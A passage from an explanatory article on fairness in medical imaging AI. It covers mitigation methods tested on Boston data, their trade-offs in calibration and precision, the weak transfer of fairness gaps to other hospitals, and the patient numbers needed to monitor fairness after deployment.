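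Mitigation worked well in Boston. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. One gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst, and the other removes information about group membership from the model's internal features.

Fairer models also did worse on measures other than AUC. For the "no finding" task, they had larger differences between groups in calibration error, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. They also had lower average precision, a measure of how often positive predictions are correct. The calibration result fits the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

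Models with a higher AUC in Boston tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Yang and colleagues compared models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and patient attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute. It was −0.50 for collapsed lungs, with sex and race combined as the attribute, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three were weakly positive.

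These correlations show that choosing the model that is fairest at the training site is unreliable. The models that were fairest on new data were often those whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's group. A developer with no records from the new site could use this criterion to choose between models that perform equally well at the training site. Because the correlations compare many different models, they don't show how much a particular correction would help or harm at a new hospital.

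### Checking the model at a new hospital

Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, and monitoring its fairness after deployment. This takes many patients. To estimate a TPR gap with a standard error of 3 points when both rates are near 0.8, a hospital needs about 356 patients with the outcome in each group, or about 3,600 patients per group if 10% have the outcome. The 49 hospitals in the mortality study had about 2,040 stays each on average, so most would have to combine several years of records or share their counts with similar hospitals.
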